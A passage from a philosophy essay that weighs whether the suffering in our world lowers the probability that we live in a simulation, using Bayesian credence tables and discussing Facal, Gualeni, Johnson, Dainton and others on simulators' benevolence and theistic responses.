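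Pearce anticipates the reply that posthuman values may be as unfathomable to us as ours are to beetles. In that case, he says, we have no reason to expect ancestor simulations at all. Running one is a recognisably human ambition, and only one of an immense number of things posthumans might do. This fairly answers anyone who predicts simulations from human curiosity but calls posthumans unfathomable when ethics comes up. It doesn't support Pearce's own forecast, though, since posthumans with unfathomable values might not be kind.

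### Facal's conclusion and his replies

Pearce is mainly interested in what our descendants will do. Facal uses similar premises to work out whether we live in a simulation. He argues that simulators would know nearly everything in their simulation, because a simulation they couldn't read would be useless to them, and that they could change nearly anything in it. If they were also benevolent, they would have prevented the suffering we see, so either our simulators are callous or we have none. Facal thinks a long history of cooperation would have made simulators benevolent, and concludes that we probably don't live in a simulation.

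He adds that a principle of charity should keep us from assuming, without good reason, that simulators are cruel. But charity is a rule for interpreting what people say and do, so it doesn't make simulators more likely to be kind.

Someone might object that the simulators set the starting conditions and then let the simulation run by itself. Facal replies that benevolent simulators would have built in an automatic stop in case the suffering became unbearable. He admits that our world may not have reached the threshold, which is a large concession, because a threshold that the Black Death and the Holocaust didn't reach would be far higher than most of us would set. Stopping the simulation might not be kind either, as Gualeni suggests that an advanced civilisation might regard it as genocide.

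Facal argues that a lone malevolent simulator would lack the resources to simulate a universe. This argument is also weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's simulators need to simulate only what people observe. If one computer could run all of human history in a fraction of a second, a single posthuman could do a great deal of harm with a few minutes of computer time.

Facal also considers more inventive possibilities. A thousand years here might last one second for the simulators, so they haven't had time to react. Or our world might be a downloadable game in which anyone can create whatever they please. He replies that each of these stories adds details to the simulation hypothesis, and a more detailed hypothesis is less probable.

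That is true of each story separately, but we want to know how likely it is that at least one is true. If ten incompatible stories each have a 3 per cent chance of being true, there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them is.

Facal says that his argument significantly lowers the probability that we live in a simulation, but that nobody can say by exactly how much. A person who began with a credence of 20 per cent already thought that we probably don't, so she needs to know how far her credence should fall.

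### How far the credence should fall

Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, attributes the figure of 20 per cent to Bostrom and derives it from five possibilities. We might create a simulated world, or we might never create one because the technology is impossible, because we find the ethical objections convincing, because we lose interest, or because we destroy ourselves first. If we have no idea which is most likely, each gets 20 per cent. If we are going to create such worlds, others have probably done so too, and we are almost certainly in one of theirs.

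A commenter on Johnson's post objected that dividing up the possibilities differently would give a different answer, and Johnson allows that the figure might be 10 or 5 per cent. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) but prefers not to name a number. Chalmers has suggested at least 25 per cent or so. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) puts it between 0.1 and 1 per cent. This example uses 20 per cent for illustration.

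Suppose for the moment that we live in a simulation. Let b be the chance that our simulators share our concern for suffering, judged before we take the suffering in our world into account. Let h be the chance that simulators who share it would still allow a world like this one. To keep things simple, assume that a world like ours was certain to contain this suffering if the simulators don't share our concern, or if there are no simulators. Then the chance of finding this much suffering in a simulation is

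L = bh + (1 − b)

and by Bayes' theorem

new credence = 0.2L ÷ (0.2L + 0.8)

| b | h | L | New credence that we live in a simulation | If we do, chance that the simulators share our concern (bh ÷ L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 4.5% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 12.1% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 18.5% | 89% |

The dispute over anthropomorphism is about b. A forecaster who accepts Facal's view that benevolence is a safe bet might choose 0.9, and one who thinks that cooperative species can easily ignore outsiders might choose 0.5. The dispute over noseeum inferences is about h. Someone who thinks we would have noticed any good reason for a world like this will choose a low h, while a reader persuaded by the sceptical theists may choose a high one. A forecaster who sets both b and h at 0.9 thinks posthumans are very likely kind, but she can infer almost nothing from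 our suffering about whether we live in a simulation.

A forecaster might look for good reasons to simulate a plague and end up 69 per cent confident that there are none. If she also thought that kind simulators would act on any good reason they had, she could set h at 0.31. With b at 0.9, her credence would fall to 8.7 per cent.

The credence is hard to push much lower. Even with h at zero and b at 0.9, it is still 2.4 per cent, because one simulator in ten doesn't care. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the simulators were kind and 99 per cent sure that kind simulators would not allow this world.

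The last column of the table gives Schwitzgebel's inference. He treats the world as evidence of its makers' character, and thinks they either can't prevent terrible things or prefer not to. Giving Hitler a heart attack, for example, could have prevented enormous atrocities, and nobody would have thought it a miracle. If the makers couldn't do even that, they designed their simulation very badly. He thinks it more likely that they could have intervened and chose not to, and concludes that our simulators, if we have any, are cruel or grossly irresponsible.

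The figures support him when h is low. A forecaster who starts out 90 per cent confident that simulators would be kind ends up only 47 per cent confident that our own are. Chalmers also suspects that any creator of our world is "at best morally imperfect". But he notes that the traditional defences of God, such as the claim that the good in the world outweighs the evil, are about as convincing for a simulator as for God.

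Two adjustments, one lowering the final credence and one raising it, would make the calculation more realistic. First, callous simulators might make many kinds of world, including hells much worse than ours and worlds with nobody in them. If there were only an even chance that they would make a world like ours, L in the first row would be 0.14 and the new credence 3.4 per cent. Second, one of Johnson's five possibilities is that ethical objections stop us from making simulations, so anyone who starts from his 20 per cent and then lowers it because kind simulators would refuse partly double-counts ethics. Leaving ethics out of the list gives four possibilities and a starting credence of 25 per cent, which falls to 6.0 per cent instead of 4.5.

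### One population in a thousand

A few civilisations could make most of the simulated worlds, so a b of 0.9 does not mean that nine out of ten civilisations are kind.

In *Reality+* (2022), which Facal quotes, Chalmers supposes that at least one in ten populations like ours eventually creates a thousand simulated populations, each about as large as itself. That makes 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 simulated populations for every unsimulated one. Without other evidence, we should be about 99 per cent confident that we live in a simulation.

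Now suppose that 99 per cent of those makers abstain for moral reasons. One population in a thousand still creates a thousand simulated ones, so there is one simulated population for every unsimulated one (0.001 × 1,000 = 1). The chance that we live in a simulation is still 50 per cent. Spam works in a similar way, because a few senders can fill everybody's inbox.

To bring the chance down to about 1 per cent, 99.99 per cent of the makers would have to abstain. If each maker created a million populations instead of a thousand, the same rate of abstention would still leave ten simulated populations for every unsimulated one. Bostrom argues more generally that the more simulations the interested civilisations run, the rarer such civilisations have to be for the chance to stay low. He therefore thinks that virtually every posthuman civilisation would need either to contain nobody with both the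 wish and the means to run them, or to have laws that reliably stopped those who did.

Fear might restrain more makers than morality would. Harris's argument in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* applies even to callous makers, and he thinks each civilisation has a strong reason to abstain whatever the others do, so nobody would have to enforce a treaty. But the same arithmetic weakens his forecast just as much. If one maker in a hundred is reckless or thinks the danger is exaggerated, the ratio is again one to one.

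We therefore have to weight b by the number of worlds each civilisation makes. Suppose nine kind civilisations and one callous one run simulations. If each kind civilisation makes 100 worlds and the callous one makes 1,000, then 900 of the 1,900 worlds have kind makers, so b is 0.47. With h at 0.1 and a starting credence of 20 per cent, the new credence is 12.5 per cent. Counting civilisations instead of worlds would make b 0.9 and the new credence 4.5 per cent.

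The weighting could also favour the hopeful forecast. Pearce's posthumans might simulate paradises and make far more worlds than any callous civilisation. If each of the nine kind civilisations made 10,000 worlds, b would be 0.99 and the new credence 2.7 per cent. Nobody knows which kind of civilisation would make more, so even a forecaster with a firm opinion about posthuman morality may be unsure about b.

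Worlds also differ in size, so strictly we should count people rather than worlds. Chalmers makes this point about very small simulations, such as one person alone in a room for a few minutes. Even if these were a million times as common as simulations of a whole planet, most simulated people would live in the planet simulations, because each holds billions. A single institute that simulated the whole fourteenth century could account for more simulated people than a million sadists who each simulated one victim.

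Applying L as well in this second method would include the same effect twice, because counting the makers who abstain already accounts for kind civilisations creating fewer worlds like ours.

### Why good simulators might allow this world

Gualeni sets evil and deranged simulators aside, so his article is in effect about h. He asks how simulators who are good by his standard could have made a world like ours, and Gualeni finds three possibilities:

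- Ours is the first simulation of its kind, and its makers didn't foresee the suffering.
- They are gathering knowledge that they expect to do enough good to justify it.
- They have forgotten about us.

The first story makes sense if the makers can't fully predict or control what they create. They may not have expected conscious beings to emerge. After seeing what happened, they might never make another such world but still think it wrong to end this one. The story explains how kind simulators could have made our world, but makes it unlikely that they did, because each civilisation has only one first simulation. If one population in ten creates a single world like ours and then stops, there is one simulated population for every ten unsimulated ones, so the chance that we live in a simulation is only about 9 per cent.

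Research doesn't have this limit, since a research programme could need thousands of worlds, so this story could raise h the most. But it fits badly with the duty to protect other beings in Gualeni's own posthuman morality hypothesis. Makers who let billions of people suffer for the benefit of their own community assume that this benefit can outweigh the duty. Gualeni remarks that people now use the same kind of utilitarian reasoning to justify intensive farming and experiments on animals. A reader who rejects such trade-offs will count these makers under 1 − b instead of h, though this doesn't make them any less likely to create worlds like ours.

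Gualeni suggests forgetfulness as the reason makers with complete control might allow suffering. They might have switched off the monitoring software by mistake, or lost access to part of a supercomputer. He thinks that otherwise they would have removed the suffering, if necessary by rewinding the simulation and editing it so that nobody had ever been hurt. This probably wouldn't work, because a child who has spent five days dying of plague has suffered, even if the makers then delete those days and start again. Gualeni himself says that editing a simulation computed all at once would only create a different simulation, without changing what people in the original had experienced. The same seems true of a simulation that runs step by step. Kind makers would therefore have to prevent the suffering, and a plan to repair it later would not excuse them.

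Bostrom has also suggested that the simulators may have given us false memories of suffering that never happened, an idea Facal discusses in a footnote. Bostrom concedes that only someone who isn't currently in pain can take this seriously. It is also hard to see why kind simulators would want us to have such memories.

Gualeni takes some comfort from his conclusions. If our creators are not evil or deranged, he writes, our suffering is probably not futile. How much comfort this offers depends on b. In the second row of the table, where b is 0.5 and h is 0.1, there is a 91 per cent chance that any simulators we have are evil or deranged.

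### Blaming the programmers

Several philosophers have used the suffering in our world to argue that we live in a simulation, at least if God exists. *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Johnson, 2011) argues that theists who say they know that God exists must accept the "very unpalatable position" that God did not design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation.

Johnson explains the reasoning with an example in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part IV* (2012). Suppose you know that Caleb is incapable of doing anything heinous, but the evidence suggests that he murdered an infant. You would conclude that somebody else did it, not that murdering infants is acceptable. Similarly, a believer knows that God is incapable of evil, yet earthquakes and diseases follow from the laws of nature. She should therefore conclude that somebody else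 designed those laws, and Johnson thinks it was most likely a programmer.

Johnson means this to embarrass believers, but Dainton, in *Natural evil*, recommends it to them as a solution. Many theists explain the evil that people do to one another by saying that God gave us free will. This doesn't explain natural evils, such as childhood cancer, unless somebody chose them. If we live in a simulation, its designers chose them. Dainton compares the amount of disease in our world to the amount of violence in the Grand Theft Auto games, because on his view designers put both there. He thinks his solution has an advantage over sceptical theism because it doesn't make God's reasons inscrutable.

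Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, suggests that the designers may have been reckless rather than sadistic, running the program even though they knew we might be conscious. He compares this with the older idea that demons corrupted nature. Life seems to require very precise settings in the laws of physics. If angels and demons had fought over those settings and neither side had won, a universe with life would be an amazing coincidence. Crummett compares it to two people struggling over a radio with twelve dials, each wanting a different station, and ending up with a clear broadcast that neither wanted. Programmers, by contrast, could simply have chosen settings that allowed life.

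Facal and Dainton start from the same suffering and reach opposite conclusions because they compare the simulation hypothesis with different alternatives. The calculation above assumed that the suffering was certain if there were no simulators. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that blind natural processes produced us. A convinced theist may think there was only a 1 per cent chance that God would create such a world directly. With b at 0.9 and h at 0.1, her credence that we live in a simulation becomes

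0.2 × 0.19 ÷ (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 83 per cent

The atheist's credence falls from 20 per cent to 4.5, while hers rises from 20 to 83. Dainton describes this effect as "Bostrom turbocharged".

But the theist hasn't accounted for a question raised in the first comment on Johnson's post: why would God let a programmer do something so terrible on such a scale? If she thinks there was also only a 1 per cent chance that God would permit that, the two small probabilities cancel and her credence drops back to 4.5 per cent. The solution works only for someone who thinks God would be much more likely to permit simulators to create a world like ours than to create it himself.

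In reply to a version of this objection, Dainton says the known laws of nature already allow people to build technologies that cause enormous suffering. A believer who thinks God was right to permit Hiroshima for the sake of free will can probably accept that God permits simulators too. Johnson, who doesn't find the free will defence convincing even for human wrongdoing, says the theist still has more to explain. Another commenter points out that sensible parents give their children only as much freedom as the children can handle.

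The solution also works only if the simulators behaved badly. If they had a good enough reason for our suffering, they did nothing wrong, and God could presumably have had a similar reason for making our world himself. If Pearce and Facal could show that b was 0.99 and h only 0.01, the theist's 83 per cent would fall to 33 per cent, even if she were sure that God would leave the simulators free to choose. A believer who explains earthquakes this way therefore can't also be confident that nearly all simulated worlds have kind makers.
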